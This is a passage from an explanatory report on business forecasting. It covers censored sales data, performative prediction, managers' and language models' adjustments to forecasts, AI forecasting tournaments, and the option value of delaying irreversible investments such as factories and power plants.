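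Better pricing technology raises iBuyers' share only so far, because they still have to keep each home empty until it sells. Nobody benefits from living there in the meantime, and a leaking roof may go unnoticed. The iBuyers in the data also avoided homes with less than a 20% chance of selling within three months, whose owners might have valued a quick sale the most. In a very fast market, owners have little reason to accept a discount. When the researchers set the typical sale time to about 30 days, the iBuyers' share fell almost to zero, and about 80% of the homes they bought as good were bad. Zillow was expanding its purchases in a similarly fast market in 2021.

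The 20% limit depends on the model's assumptions, so it is less certain than the facts about which homes iBuyers bought. Buchak and colleagues assumed that half of owners are in a hurry, though assuming 15% or 25% gave similar results. The data come from years when house prices were mostly rising, and from homes that iBuyers chose because they were easy to price. Adverse selection is probably worse among the homes they avoided.

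### Sales records that miss demand

*What is the Value of Censored Data?* describes recorded sales as the smaller of demand and stock. Statisticians call such data censored. One example is the fan retailer's total for the summer it sold out.

Wang, Gu and colleagues (2025), in *FreshRetailNet-50K*, measured how stockouts bias demand forecasts at the Chinese grocery company Dingdong, using hourly sales and stock records for 863 fresh products at 898 stores. Fewer than 2% of products were out of stock after the morning delivery, but 26% were by 8 p.m. A neural network trained on the raw sales data underestimated demand by 7.4% overall and by 11.5% for fast-selling products. The true shortfall may be larger, because the researchers tested only on periods without stockouts, and demand was probably higher when products sold out.

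If a firm sets its next order using these records, the error can grow. Suppose weekly demand is equally likely to be 80, 90, 100, 110 or 120 units. A shop that wants to meet demand in 80% of weeks orders the average plus 0.84 standard deviations, which is 112. In weeks when customers want 120, it records 112. Every few months it repeats the calculation on the new records, and its order falls to 109, then 107, 105 and 104, before settling at about 102. It now runs out in two weeks of five instead of one. Recorded sales never exceed the order, so the shortage isn't visible in the sales file alone.

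Pedregal and Trapero (2024), in *Censored Data Forecasting*, simulated a year of such a loop with random daily demand. The shop aimed to meet demand on 80% of days, but with a forecasting model that treated sales as demand, it did so on only 50.9% and lost 3,522 units of sales. With a target of 99%, it reached 97.4%, because a shop with that much stock rarely runs out and so records nearly all its demand. Pedregal and Trapero add that a real manager would raise the forecasts long before service fell to 50.9%.

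Public test data have the same problem. Wang and colleagues note that the M5 sales data from Walmart, used in several of the comparisons above, don't mark stockouts. A model that scores well on these data is good at forecasting sales, but a buyer needs a forecast of demand, including what customers would have bought if the item had been in stock.

Lenders have a one-sided version of the problem because they see repayments only on the loans they make. Defaults will reveal that a model has wrongly rated a group as safe, but if it wrongly rates a group as risky, the lender turns those applicants away and never gets the repayment data that would reveal the mistake.

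### The airline that reserved too few seats

*Models of the Spiral-Down Effect in Revenue Management* (Cooper, Homem-de-Mello and Kleywegt, 2006) studies how airlines decide how many seats to hold back for full-fare customers. The standard rule is a form of the critical ratio. If a discount ticket costs 70% of the full fare, the airline reserves a number of seats equal to the 30% quantile of full-fare demand.

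The rule assumes that full-fare demand doesn't depend on how many discount tickets are for sale. But some customers who would pay full fare buy a discount ticket if they can, so full-fare sales fall when the airline offers more discount tickets. The airline interprets this as low full-fare demand and reserves fewer full-fare seats on the next flight, which puts still more discount tickets on sale.

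An example from an earlier version by Kleywegt, Cooper and Homem-de-Mello (2004) has 100 seats, a full fare of 1 and a discount fare of 0.7. On average, 50 customers who want only discount tickets arrive first, then 50 who are flexible, then 50 who will buy only at full fare. The best choice is to reserve 95 seats for full-fare customers, which brings in about 97 in revenue. The mistaken model's first recommendation is to reserve 70, which would still bring in about 91 if the airline never updated it. But if the airline keeps updating the model with its full-fare sales, the number of reserved seats falls toward the worst possible level, where revenue is only about 71.

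### Forecasts that change what they predict

A forecast can also change the outcome it predicts. *Performative Prediction* (Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues, 2020) calls such predictions performative and gives the example of a bank that charges more interest to borrowers it considers risky, which makes them more likely to default.

Suppose that 6% of a group of borrowers would default at the standard interest rate, and that for each percentage point of defaults its model predicts, a bank raises the rate enough to add 0.4 percentage points of actual defaults. The bank retrains the model every year.

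| Year | Predicted defaults | Actual defaults |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 6.0% | 8.4% |
| 2 | 8.4% | 9.4% |
| 3 | 9.4% | 9.7% |
| Later years | 10.0% | 10.0% |

The forecasts settle at 6 ÷ (1 − 0.4), or 10%. From then on they are perfectly calibrated, so comparing predictions with outcomes doesn't reveal that the bank's own pricing causes four of every ten defaults. If each percentage point of predicted defaults added more than one point of actual defaults, the forecasts would rise with every retraining.

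Perdomo and colleagues call a model performatively stable if retraining it on the data it produces gives back the same model. They proved that repeated retraining leads to a stable model if the loss function is smooth and strongly curved and small changes in the model have only small effects on the data. If any of these conditions fails, retraining may never produce a stable model.

A stable model does not always have the lowest error once its own effect on outcomes is taken into account. The model that does is called performatively optimal. In the paper's coin-flip example, the chance of heads depends partly on the forecast. With one choice of numbers, the stable model predicts 62.5% and heads comes up 62.5% of the time. The optimal model predicts 66.7%, and heads comes up 63.3% of the time. Its forecast is less well calibrated, but it pushes the coin further from 50%, which makes the coin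 easier to predict. A bank that chose its model by accuracy alone could therefore end up with one that made borrowers' outcomes more predictable, whether or not this was good for its profits.

*Outside the Echo Chamber* (2021) reports that retraining can settle on the stable model with the highest error of all. *When Predictions Shape Reality* (2026) describes a variant that limits how much the model can change at each retraining, which can help it settle but doesn't improve the result for the firm.

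A large buyer can raise the prices that it later uses to make forecasts. The model by Buchak and colleagues predicts that house prices rise by 0.8% when iBuyers enter a market, and actual prices rose more where iBuyers had a larger share. An iBuyer's purchases also enter the sales records that it uses to value the next home. If it overpays by 4% on one in ten of an area's sales, the average recorded price there rises by 0.4%, which raises its next offers.

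### What it costs to get better data

A firm can correct its demand estimates for stockouts if it knows when they happened. *In-Context Learning for Data-Driven Censored Inventory Control* (2026) describes the standard method, which chooses the demand distribution that makes the whole sales record most likely. If stock was left over, demand equaled sales, so the method uses the probability of exactly that number. If the product sold out at 112 units, it uses the probability that demand was at least 112.

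In the simulation by Pedregal and Trapero, a model of this kind met demand on 75.1% of days instead of 50.9%. Lost sales fell from 3,522 units to 639, but excess stock rose from 1,596 units to 2,914. Adding hourly sales data to the model reduced lost sales to 393 units and excess stock to 2,322.

Wang and colleagues instead estimated sales for the missing hours from sales in other hours, promotions and weather, and trained the forecasting model on the completed data. With their best estimation method, the model's forecasts went from 7.4% too low overall to 2.6% too high, and its average error fell from 31.8% to 29.0%. For slow-selling products, however, the forecasts went from 1.7% too low to 7.8% too high. A grocer that applied the correction to every product would throw away more of the slow sellers.

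Promotions distort sales in the other direction because customers buy more than they otherwise would. Retailers often adjust for both effects with rules of thumb, but *A Deep Learning Framework for Quantile Demand Forecasting in E-commerce* points out that they can't check the results without knowing true demand. Everyday necessities are less affected because they rarely sell out or go on promotion.

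No method can measure demand above the highest stock level a shop has ever held. Estimates above that level depend on the shape of the assumed curve, which may be wrong. The shop can check the shape only by sometimes ordering more than it thinks it needs. For the fan retailer, 100 extra fans cost at most $500, the same amount it loses by missing 25 sales.

When forecasts change outcomes or decide which outcomes the firm sees, it can use a random holdout. It picks a small share of cases at random, treats them as if it had no forecast, and trains the next model on their outcomes. A lender might approve a random 2% of the applicants it would normally reject, and some of them will default. *Holdouts set for safe predictive model updating* (2022) gives the total cost for N cases with n in the holdout:

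total cost = (cost per holdout case × n) + (cost per other case × (N − n))

A larger holdout improves the next model, which lowers the cost of each case outside the holdout. The firm pays for the holdout now but benefits only after the next update. Suppose each holdout case costs $50, and each other case costs $20 plus $300 divided by the square root of n, the number of holdout cases. With 100,000 cases in total, the holdout size that minimizes total cost is about 6,500, or 6.5%. With 10,000 cases it is about 1,500, or 15%, so a small firm has to hold out a larger share of its cases.

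In many places, home buyers can get data more cheaply from public deeds, which show what a home sold for after its owner declined their offer. A company that builds one plant every few years can't build plants at random, and it will never learn what the rejected sites would have earned.

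## How managers adjust forecasts and how they use language models

Most firms let staff adjust a model's forecast before placing orders based on it. In *Producing more efficient demand forecasts*, Fildes, Goodwin and colleagues (2006) observed this process at four companies. At the start of each period, software produced a forecast for each product. People from forecasting, marketing, production and sales then met to review promotion plans, weather forecasts, stock levels and recent forecast errors, and agreed on a final figure.

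### What people do to the number

The best reason to change a forecast is an event that isn't in the model's data. The fan buyer raised her forecast because a rival store had closed, and a food company's planner might do the same before a television campaign.

Sometimes the adjusted forecast is really a target. Suppose the retailer's sales director has promised head office sales of 1,300 fans, and the planner enters 1,300 as the median forecast instead of 1,000. If the software scales the whole distribution to match, the 80% quantile rises from 1,250 to 1,625, and the retailer orders 375 extra fans. The ordering rule works only if the forecast is unbiased. Fildes and colleagues cite a survey of product managers at one multinational, in which 92% thought organizational politics influenced their forecasts. Politics can push forecasts down as well as up. In a 1994 survey of American firms, 70%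 of respondents preferred to forecast too low.

An overlay applies one rule to many forecasts, such as adding 5% to every forecast in one region, so a wrong rule biases them all in the same direction. Zillow allegedly used overlays on its pricing model.

Planners can also leave a forecast unchanged. At the four companies they did this with 81% of forecasts, which usually did little harm. But the manufacturers' unchanged forecasts missed by 60% on average, while repeating the previous month's sales would have missed by 38%. The software had the smaller median miss (14% against 22%), so a limited number of very bad forecasts must have raised its average. Planners could probably have caught many of these by comparing the forecasts with the previous month's sales.

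### Adjustments at four companies

*Effective forecasting and judgmental adjustments* (Fildes, Goodwin and colleagues, 2009) covers more than 60,000 forecasts and their outcomes at four companies. Judgmental adjustments made forecasts more accurate on average at three of the four. Large adjustments tended to help, while small ones often made forecasts less accurate. Upward adjustments were much less likely to help than downward ones.

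According to the 2006 version, three of the four companies were manufacturers (of drugs, food and household products) that forecast monthly and adjusted between 61% and 92% of their forecasts. The fourth was a retailer that forecast weekly and adjusted 8% to 14%. The table shows median errors as a percentage of actual sales.

| Adjustment | Size of error, software | Size of error, final | Bias, software | Bias, final |
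|---|---|---|---|---|
| Manufacturers, up | 20% | 18% | 10% too low | 9% too high |
| Manufacturers, down | 21% | 16% | 14% too high | 2% too low |
| Retailer, up | 21% | 43% | None | 39% too high |
| Retailer, down | 25% | 21% | 22% too high | 4% too low |

The forecasts that planners lowered were usually too high, and the planners cut them by about the right amount. The forecasts that the manufacturers' planners raised were usually too low, but the planners raised them too far. These increases reduced the median error slightly but raised the average error from 29% to 40%, because some were far too large. The forecasts that the retailer's planners raised had no bias to begin with. Sales came in below the software's figure in 51% of those cases, so the planners did no better than chance at choosing the direction. Repeating last week's sales would have been more accurate than the adjusted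 forecasts.

The data don't support the explanation that planners were wrong only about timing, such as the month in which a promotion would lift sales. When the manufacturers' planners raised a forecast just after an adjustment in the wrong direction, 43% of those increases were in the wrong direction too. Planners also learned little from their errors. For the retailer's upward adjustments, the software's forecast, recent sales and recent errors together explained about three-quarters of the variation in the final error, so a simple formula could have removed much of it.

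The software at these companies predicted each product's sales only from its past sales, so it had no information about coming promotions. Planners have less to add to a modern model that takes prices and promotions as inputs. However, the pattern has held up in other data. Fildes and Goodwin describe a later project on about 147,000 forecasts from six studies, in which planners sometimes adjusted a forecast just because the previous one had been far off. In the six datasets of *Judgmental Adjustments in Demand Planning* (Fildes, Goodwin and De Baets, 2023), planners' changes improved accuracy and reduced bias only about half the time, and downward adjustments again did better than upward ones.

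### Two experiments that measured profit

Two field experiments at retailers of car and other spare parts measured what managers' changes did to profit. They came to opposite results.

*Field Experiment on the Profit Implications of Merchants' Discretionary Power* (Kesavan and Kushwaha, 2020) studied a data-driven tool that flagged parts for removal from stores. Merchants, the staff responsible for a product range, could overrule the tool and keep a part on the shelf. For each of about 4,400 flagged parts, the retailer followed the tool in a random 15% of stores and the merchants in the rest. The merchants' overrides reduced profitability by 5.77% overall. The overrides raised profits on parts whose sales were still growing but lowered profits on mature and declining parts, which have a long sales history for the tool to use.

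In the experiment described earlier from *Profit Implications of Judgmental Adjustments to Forecast Inputs*, merchants could change only the forecast that fed the ordering algorithm, and profitability rose by 4.92%. The experiment covered 17,476 products and 24 merchants. According to its *Web Appendix* (Kesavan, Kushwaha and Steele), the tenth of products with the highest gross margins produced 66% of the total gain, and the next tenth another 31%. Among products in the lower half by margin, adjustments made no difference or slightly reduced profit. Merchants still changed 79% of the low-margin forecasts for established products, compared with 82% of the high-margin ones.

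The appendix also shows when an adjustment improves accuracy. If e is the model's error and a is the adjustment, the spread of the final error is

variance of final error = variance of e + variance of a + 2 × covariance of e and a

Every adjustment adds its own variance to the forecast error. Adjustments reduce the total only if they offset the model's errors strongly enough that the covariance between the two is below minus half the variance of the adjustments. Suppose the model is typically off by 40 units and a planner's adjustments are typically 20 units. If the adjustments are unrelated to the model's errors, the typical error rises to 45. It stays at 40 if the correlation is −0.25 and falls to 32 if the correlation is −0.6. A planner with real knowledge can therefore still make the forecast worse. At the parts chain, the adjustments added 2,361 to the variance and removed 4,130, a net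 reduction of 1,768. On growing products, the mean squared error fell from 5.98 to 2.35, nearly all because of this kind of knowledge or corrected bias. It hardly changed on established products.

Letting people edit forecasts but not orders is sensible, although the two experiments don't prove it, because they differ in the products they cover as well as in what the merchants could change. A merchant may know that a new car model is selling well in one region, but that doesn't help them weigh storage costs against missed sales across thousands of parts. *Demand Planning for the Digital Supply Chain* went further, using a laboratory experiment and a field study to test an algorithm that learned from past cases how much weight to give the human forecast and how much to give its own. The algorithm's forecasts were more accurate than those that people had adjusted freely.

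### Distrust after a mistake

People are often harder on an algorithm than on a person who makes the same mistake. Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey called this algorithm aversion in 2015. In their experiments, people who had watched an algorithm make forecasts were less willing to rely on it than people who had not, even if they had seen it do better than the human alternative.

Walton College's *Does AI Change How Demand Planners Adjust Forecasts?* summarizes two laboratory experiments and about 575,000 observations from a multinational retailer that was changing its forecasting system. Forecast performance mattered most to managers' decisions, but they made larger adjustments after poor results when they believed an AI had produced the forecast. If a planner raises next week's order because last week's forecast was 50 pallets short, the adjustment helps only if the shortfall will continue.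 Showing people their own record may not stop them from making harmful adjustments. Fildes and colleagues cite a 1995 experiment in which people kept adjusting forecasts although the screen showed that this was reducing their accuracy and losing them money.

Pure judgment is a poor alternative to a model. *Predictably Unpredictable?* examines seasonal products that a company replaces every year, so new items have no sales history. A machine-learning model trained on comparable past products had 24% less error than the experts' forecasts.

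An override is worth making when the planner can name a fact missing from the model, such as a competitor's closure or a product launched last month, and enough money is at stake to justify the effort. Overrides do harm when they rest on a general feeling that sales ought to be higher, or when the planner's bonus depends on the forecast. Fildes and colleagues cite a study of 13 large manufacturers in which managers were rewarded differently for forecasting too high and too low, which biased their forecasts. If planners record a reason with each change, the firm can later check which reasons led to better forecasts.

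### Language models as adjusters

A language model can read the promotion calendar and the trade press as a planner does, so some companies may prefer to have it adjust forecasts instead. *Bridging the Last Mile of Time Series Forecasting with LLM Agents* (2026) proposes using an agent, meaning a language model that takes a series of actions with software tools, to revise a baseline forecast. The agent may choose only from a limited set of changes and must have evidence for each. The design is meant to address bias, overreaction and unrecorded changes, which are known faults of manual adjustment.

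Evidence for using language models in stock control is encouraging. In *AI Agents for Inventory Control* (2026), language models improved on standard inventory algorithms by noticing changes in demand, using general knowledge about seasons and spotting supply disruptions. People then improved on the language models, often through the same kind of reasoning. They stepped in right after demand spikes, and they ordered fewer blazers in summer and more as autumn approached. If people and the model reason alike, part of the person's contribution is to recheck information the model already had.

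Models that adjust forecasts also make the mistakes planners make. *JudgeCast* (2026) tested a system that adjusts forecasts using outside variables, and examined its failures on data from PJM, an American electricity market. Sometimes the system moved the forecast in the wrong direction, and sometimes it changed a forecast that was already close. It also corrected in only one direction when the baseline was too low early in the period and too high later. Similar past cases generally supported the wrong-direction and unneeded adjustments. When an adjustment was unneeded, nothing known at the time would have shown that the baseline was already so close.

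### How a forecasting agent reaches a probability

For a one-off event, such as a regulator's decision on a plant, an agent has no baseline to adjust and must estimate the probability itself. *AI forecasting in 2026* (2026) draws on 11 analyses from Metaculus, a platform where people and programs (bots) forecast public events. The better bots follow roughly this procedure.

1. Search for news and data on the question, then search again for whatever the first results left open.
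2. Work out a base rate, which is how often similar events have happened. If regulators approved 24 of 40 comparable plants within the same time, the base rate is 60%.
3. Think through how the event might happen and how it might not, and settle on a probability. A report of strong local opposition might lower the 60% to 45%.
4. Repeat the process several times, often with different language models, and take the median or average.
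5. Correct the result using the bot's past record, and perhaps cap it so that it is never close to 0% or 100%.

For a quantity such as next quarter's sales, a forecasting bot gives several quantiles and a program builds a distribution from them. Metaculus's own bots all use one standard prompt. According to Metaculus, it contains instructions to give the time remaining, the outcome if nothing changes, and a scenario for each answer, along with a reminder that the world usually changes slowly.

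*AI forecasting in 2026* reports that removing search from one system in a live test made its Brier score, the average squared gap between the stated probability and the outcome, 3.6 times worse. Prize-winning bots in late 2025 made about 28 model calls per question, compared with 7 for the others, and the top 15 winners spent around $1.40 per question. These figures come from a survey, and the better bot makers may simply have been willing to spend more. Simple errors can cancel out a lot of good reasoning. One bot lost 80 points on a single question because it mixed up units, which could easily happen with a planning question about tonnes or megawatts.

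### The record against professional forecasters

Metaculus regularly compares a team of its ten best bots with ten professional forecasters, using questions whose answers nobody yet knows. *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026) reports that the professionals led by 0.26 points per question, a statistical tie (p = 0.935). They had led by between 9 and 20 points in each tournament from mid-2024 to mid-2025, and by 1.25 in spring 2026.

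On a yes-or-no question, the score is 100 times the natural logarithm of the ratio between the probabilities that the two teams gave to the actual outcome. If one team gave that outcome 50%, a gap of 20 points means the other gave it 61%, and a gap of 0.26 points means the other gave it 50.13%.

The top ten bots tied with the professionals, but one side could still be more skilled. Wilson's figures imply a standard error of about 3 points, so the results would also fit a true lead of about 6 points for either side. That is roughly the difference between giving the correct outcome a 53% chance and a 50% chance. The top ten are also a select group, and a team of all 274 bots scored 12 points below the professionals. Four of the ten professionals each outscored every bot. In spring 2026, for the first time, none of the bots running on Metaculus's standard prompt reached the top ten. A manager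 who types a question into a chatbot is therefore unlikely to get a forecast as good as those that tied with the professionals.

Another test, ForecastBench, gives similar results but has attracted more criticism. In July 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute reported in *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* that several AI systems were statistically indistinguishable from superforecasters, people with outstanding forecasting records. Good Judgment, which sells human forecasts, objects in *Not So Fast* that the institute last collected human forecasts in 2024 and has had to extrapolate since. The objection is sound, and the institute acknowledges this limitation.

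Another criticism is that some of the benchmark's questions come from prediction markets, and forecasters see the market price. *The copier line* finds that 442 of 527 forecasters on the benchmark scored worse than the price they were shown, and that none demonstrably beat it. This criticism matters more for planning because no market sets a price on questions such as whether a company's new warehouse will be full in 2031.

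### Why short questions are weak evidence about long plans

All the spring 2026 questions had answers by May. Typical ones asked how many cars Tesla would deliver in the first quarter and whether OpenAI would file to go public before March 15. Predicting no change is a strong strategy on questions like these. A situation with a 2% chance of changing each month has a 94% chance of lasting three months but only a 9% chance of lasting ten years. A forecaster can therefore do well on quarterly questions by knowing the current situation, but the value of a plant depends mostly on how things change.

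Company forecasts also depend on different information. Bots get much of their advantage from searching public news, which covers Tesla's deliveries widely. Demand for one company's product in 2032 depends on customers' private plans, decisions competitors haven't made yet and what the company itself does with the forecast. An agent with access to internal files would know more, but tournament scores don't measure how well it would use them. A company's question may also be unclear. Metaculus writes precise rules for settling each question, whereas "will the Asian business succeed?" has no agreed definition of success.

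A firm can't reliably test a language model on old decisions by asking it in 2026 to forecast from the position of 2016, because the model's training data covers what happened in between. *AI forecasting in 2026* cites an experiment in which telling models to pretend not to know the outcome left a 52% gap in Brier score compared with models that had no information about it. Testing the model on new ten-year forecasts would avoid this problem but take ten years.

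Companies can still use the bots' proven skill by breaking a plan into short-term questions, such as whether a permit will arrive by March, whether a supplier will raise its price this year or whether a rival will announce a plant. The firm can check the answers to these questions against what happens. Estimating demand in 2036 from those answers still depends on people's assumptions.

### Executives who consulted ChatGPT

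The tournaments test machines working alone, but managers typically consult a language model and then decide for themselves. *AI made executives worse at stock picking* (Çelebi, 2025) describes an experiment, published in *Harvard Business Review* in 2025, in which more than 300 managers and executives looked at a recent chart of Nvidia's share price and forecast where it would go. Some consulted ChatGPT and others discussed the question with peers. Those who used ChatGPT became more optimistic and overconfident, and their forecasts were less accurate than those of the peer discussion group.

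The accuracy finding is the weakest because everyone forecast the same stock, Nvidia, so the ranking depended on how one price moved. A sudden rally would have made the optimists more accurate. The shift toward optimism doesn't depend on the outcome, but it was measured against peer discussion, so some of the gap may have come from colleagues talking each other out of high forecasts. Nvidia's price had also risen steeply, so people or models that extend recent trends would naturally have forecast too high. The effect might have been smaller for a company with a steadier price.

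By contrast, *AI forecasting in 2026* cites an experiment with 991 people in which a GPT-4 Turbo assistant made their forecasts 24% to 28% more accurate. Both experiments used models that are now well out of date, so neither is a good measure of how much a current model would help or mislead an executive.

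## How forecast errors become fixed once money is committed

The fan retailer's mistake was over by autumn, but a firm that builds a factory on a wrong forecast may be left with the building for decades. Such an irreversible commitment may be worth delaying, even if the forecast shows a profit.

### The value of waiting a year

In their 1994 book *Investment Under Uncertainty*, the economists Avinash Dixit and Robert Pindyck explain this using the example of a factory that costs $1,600 and makes one widget a year forever. A widget sells for $200 today. Next year the price will move to either $300 or $100, with equal chances, and stay there. The interest rate is 10%, so an income of $200 a year forever, starting next year, is worth 200 ÷ 0.1 = $2,000 today.

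value of building now = 200 + 2,000 − 1,600 = $600

The usual rule in corporate finance is to invest if the net present value is positive. But the firm can also wait a year and build only if the price rises. The factory would then be worth $300 + $3,000 = $3,300, which is $1,700 more than it costs to build. There is a 50% chance of this gain, and it would come a year from now.

value of waiting = 0.5 × 1,700 ÷ 1.1 = $773

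The difference of $173 is the option value of waiting. By waiting, the firm gives up $200 of income this year but avoids the risk of paying $1,600 for a factory that turns out to be worth only $1,100.

Fisher (1997), in *Investment Under Uncertainty and Option Value in Environmental Economics*, shows that the same idea had appeared twenty years earlier in a different field. In 1974 he and Kenneth Arrow studied whether to develop a piece of land that nobody could later restore. In both problems, the value of learning comes from the gap between two quantities:

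average result of the best choice in each future − result of the best choice for the average future

In the factory example, the best choices in the two futures earn $1,700 and $0, or $850 on average. The best choice for the average future, a price of $200, earns $600. Ignoring the delay, choosing after the price is known can never earn less on average than choosing for the average price. Since both results are a year away, learning the price is worth (850 − 600) ÷ 1.1, or just over $227 today. The year's delay costs just under $55, which leaves the $173 gain from waiting.

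Fisher stresses that waiting has value only because the firm learns something. If it would know no more next year than it does now, waiting would cost $55. Even a better forecast may not justify waiting. If the firm must decide after a year and has learned only a new forecast of whether the price will be high or low, that forecast would have to be right about 83% of the time for the wait to pay.

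### What an overconfident forecast hides

The calculation depends on the probability of the high price, which in practice comes from a forecast. If that probability is p, building now is worth 2,000p − 400 and waiting is worth 1,700p ÷ 1.1.

| Chance of the high price | Build now | Wait a year |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | $600 | $773 |
| 80% | $1,200 | $1,236 |
| 88% | $1,360 | $1,360 |
| 90% | $1,400 | $1,391 |
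| 95% | $1,500 | $1,468 |

If a model outputs a 90% chance of the high price, building now looks $9 better than waiting. If the true chance is 50%, building now is worth $600 to the firm on average, while waiting is worth $773. The overconfident forecast therefore costs the firm $173 on average, and a calculation that uses the model's own probabilities doesn't show this loss.

Overconfidence changes when the firm builds only if it pushes the forecast probability of a high price past 88%. If the forecast is 80% when the true probability is 50%, the firm overestimates the project's value but still waits. Underestimating the probability costs less. A firm that waits because of an 80% forecast loses $32 if the true probability is 95%. Waiting would cost only $55 even if the high price were certain, whereas building now would lose $400 if the low price were certain. A firm that doubts its model's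 calibration therefore has a reason to lean toward waiting, at least with these costs.

The size of the good outcome does not affect when the firm should build. If the high price were $400 instead of $300, both options would gain $500 and the gap would still be $173. If the low price were $50 instead of $100, building now would be worth only $350, while waiting would still be worth $773. A firm deciding when to build should therefore check the lower quantiles of its forecasts especially carefully.

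### When waiting is the mistake

Waiting costs the firm this year's income and any sales that go to competitors who act sooner, according to *Real Options*, a set of Baylor University lecture notes. The factory calculation includes the lost income but not the sales lost to competitors. If a rival used the year to permanently take 12% of the factory's future income, waiting would be worth $593, and the firm should build now.

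Waiting can also leave customers without something they need. In August 2020, a heat wave pushed California's electricity demand above the level planners had prepared for. This and other problems led grid operators to order power cuts that affected nearly half a million people, according to the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists' *Why data center growth forecasts are essential to mitigating their impact* (2026). Customers' losses belong in the calculation too. In the factory example, a shortage that costs more than $173 during the year would justify building at once.

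Sometimes a firm can learn how much work a project needs only by starting it. In a separate paper, Pindyck distinguishes this kind of uncertainty from uncertainty about the prices of labor and materials, which change whether or not the firm builds. His example is the decision to start or continue a nuclear plant in the 1980s. Waiting would not have shown how hard the plant was to finish. A first investment can also open up later ones, as research and development does. Dixit and Pindyck write in *The Options Approach to Capital Investment* that firms that ignore the value of these later opportunities invest too little, and that uncertainty can sometimes be a reason to speed up investment.

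### What used equipment sells for

If the firm could sell an unwanted factory for what it had paid, building now would be worth $827 and there would be no reason to wait. *Displaced Capital* (Ramey and Shapiro, 2001) measured how far the resale price of real equipment falls below its original price. The study covered three large aerospace plants in southern California that closed or wound down in the 1990s, after the Cold War ended and military orders collapsed. Its data include both prices for 127 items from one plant.

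The equipment sold for an average of 28 cents per dollar of replacement cost, after allowing for its age. The estimated loss on an item resold immediately after purchase was 41% for forklifts, 62% for machine tools and 83% for profilers, very large machines that cut parts for wings and fuselages.

In the factory example, resale prices this low make no difference. If the low price occurs, the factory is still worth $1,100 to its owner if it keeps running, but would sell for only about $945 at the forklift rate. Building now would match waiting only if the owner could recover at least 92.5% of the cost.

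Airliners come close to that. At Ramey and Shapiro's request, another researcher made a similar estimate from 391 sales of used aircraft and found a discount of about 3%, not statistically different from zero. An airline can sell a plane to another airline anywhere in the world. Those sales also took place while the industry was growing, so sellers usually had willing buyers.

Aerospace equipment was worth less partly because other industries had no use for its special features. One plant's wind tunnel could produce winds of 270 miles per hour, but its new owner rented it mostly to customers who needed only low speeds, such as bicycle helmet designers. Other aerospace companies paid about 40% more than outsiders for similar equipment, but few of them were buying because their orders had fallen too. If most firms in an industry rely on similar forecasts and overbuild together, they will probably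 have to sell their equipment in a market like this one.

Selling quickly also lowers the price. The plant with the detailed records first held a private sale over four months, and equipment sold for about 55% more there than at the later public auction. Many owners don't sell at all. During an earlier slump, one of the plants ran at very low output for almost ten years without selling its equipment. Ramey and Shapiro think this may have been sensible, because the machines would have sold for so little and orders might have recovered. Buildings can be even harder to sell. When an old plant closes, removing asbestos and meeting other environmental rules can cost more than the site would sell for, so owners often tear it down.

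The slump and the small sample limit how far these figures apply elsewhere. They may still understate the problem in other industries, since an auction expert rated aerospace equipment 10 out of 10 for ease of resale to other industries and steel equipment only 2. Inventory is usually far easier to sell off. A shop can clear unsold fans in a few weeks by cutting the price, although Zillow took much longer to sell its homes. The owner of an overbuilt warehouse can look for other tenants but may have to accept a much lower rent.

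### Building time, debt and contracts

Long construction times force firms to commit before they can check the forecast. The Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists gives typical times of about four years for a large gas power plant and more than ten for an overhead transmission line. The most recent American nuclear expansion took nearly twenty years. The firm keeps spending during construction, and each payment makes it more sensible to finish even a bad project.

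Suppose the firm has spent $1,000 of the factory's $1,600 cost when it learns that the price will be $100. Finishing the factory would take another $600 and make it worth $1,100, so the firm would end up $500 better off than if it stopped. The project as a whole would still lose $500. If the firm had spent only $300, finishing would take another $1,300, and it should stop.

When an organization borrows to act on a forecast, it still owes the debt if the forecast proves wrong. In the late 1960s and early 1970s, forecasters expected the Pacific Northwest to run short of electricity by the 1980s, because demand had grown by 7% a year for twenty years, a rate that doubles demand about every ten years. The Washington Public Power Supply System began building five nuclear plants, financed partly by municipal bonds. Then the energy shocks of the 1970s broke the trend. The utility finished only one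 plant, and in July 1983 it announced that it could not pay $2.25 billion of its bonds, which lost nearly 90% of their value. The Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists reports that some customers still pay for the unfinished reactors through their monthly bills.

A long contract also fixes a forecast error in place, even if nothing is built. Under a take-or-pay contract, buyers must pay for the electricity or gas they reserve, whether or not they use it. This protects the supplier, but a buyer that forecast too much demand keeps paying for the excess until the contract ends.

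### Putting more money into a failing plan

People may also make an error worse by adding money to defend their original decision. Psychologists call this escalation of commitment. In the best-known experiment, Barry Staw's from 1976, participants played financial executives. Some chose which of two parts of a company would receive $10 million, while others read that someone else had made the choice. Both groups then saw five years of results and divided another $20 million between the two parts. People gave more to the failing part if they had chosen it themselves.

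Later attempts to repeat the experiment have had mixed results. *Escalation of commitment is independent of numeracy and cognitive reflection* (Białek, Węgrzyn and Meyers, 2021) found no such effect among 365 participants, a sample about 50% larger than Staw's. Participants gave more to whichever part looked more promising. Unlike Staw's participants, they did not have to justify their first choice in writing, which may have made them less attached to it. A preregistered replication, *A Replication and Extension of Three Studies Investigating Escalation of Commitment* (2025), found partial support for Staw's result.

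A manager who continues with a disappointing project may be making the right choice rather than escalating. Finishing a half-built factory, for example, can make sense after most of the money is spent. The choice depends on whether the finished project would be worth more than the money still needed to complete it. Judging this requires a new forecast, which can be biased if the people who make it also proposed the project.

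### Twelve utilities and their forecasts

Few companies publish their long-range forecasts, but many American electric utilities must file theirs with regulators. *Load Forecasting in Electric Utility Integrated Resource Planning* (Carvallo, Larsen and colleagues, 2016) compared the plans that 12 utilities in the western United States filed in the mid-2000s with what happened up to 2014. Eleven of the 12 overestimated the growth of electricity use. The table shows six of them, and its last column gives the total forecast error over the period as a share of the electricity actually used.

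| Utility | Forecast growth per year | Actual growth per year | Total error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Portland General Electric | 2.6% | 0.2% | 19% too high |
| Nevada Power | 2.3% | 0.1% | 13% too high |
| PNM (New Mexico) | 2.2% | −1.4% | 7% too high |
| PacifiCorp | 1.9% | 1.3% | 6% too high |
| Los Angeles | 0.6% | 0.0% | 6% too high |
| NorthWestern Energy | 0.6% | 1.2% | 2% too low |

An annual growth rate that is 2 percentage points too high makes a forecast about 22% too high after ten years. Peak demand determines how many power plants a utility needs, and eight of the 11 utilities that forecast it overestimated its growth.

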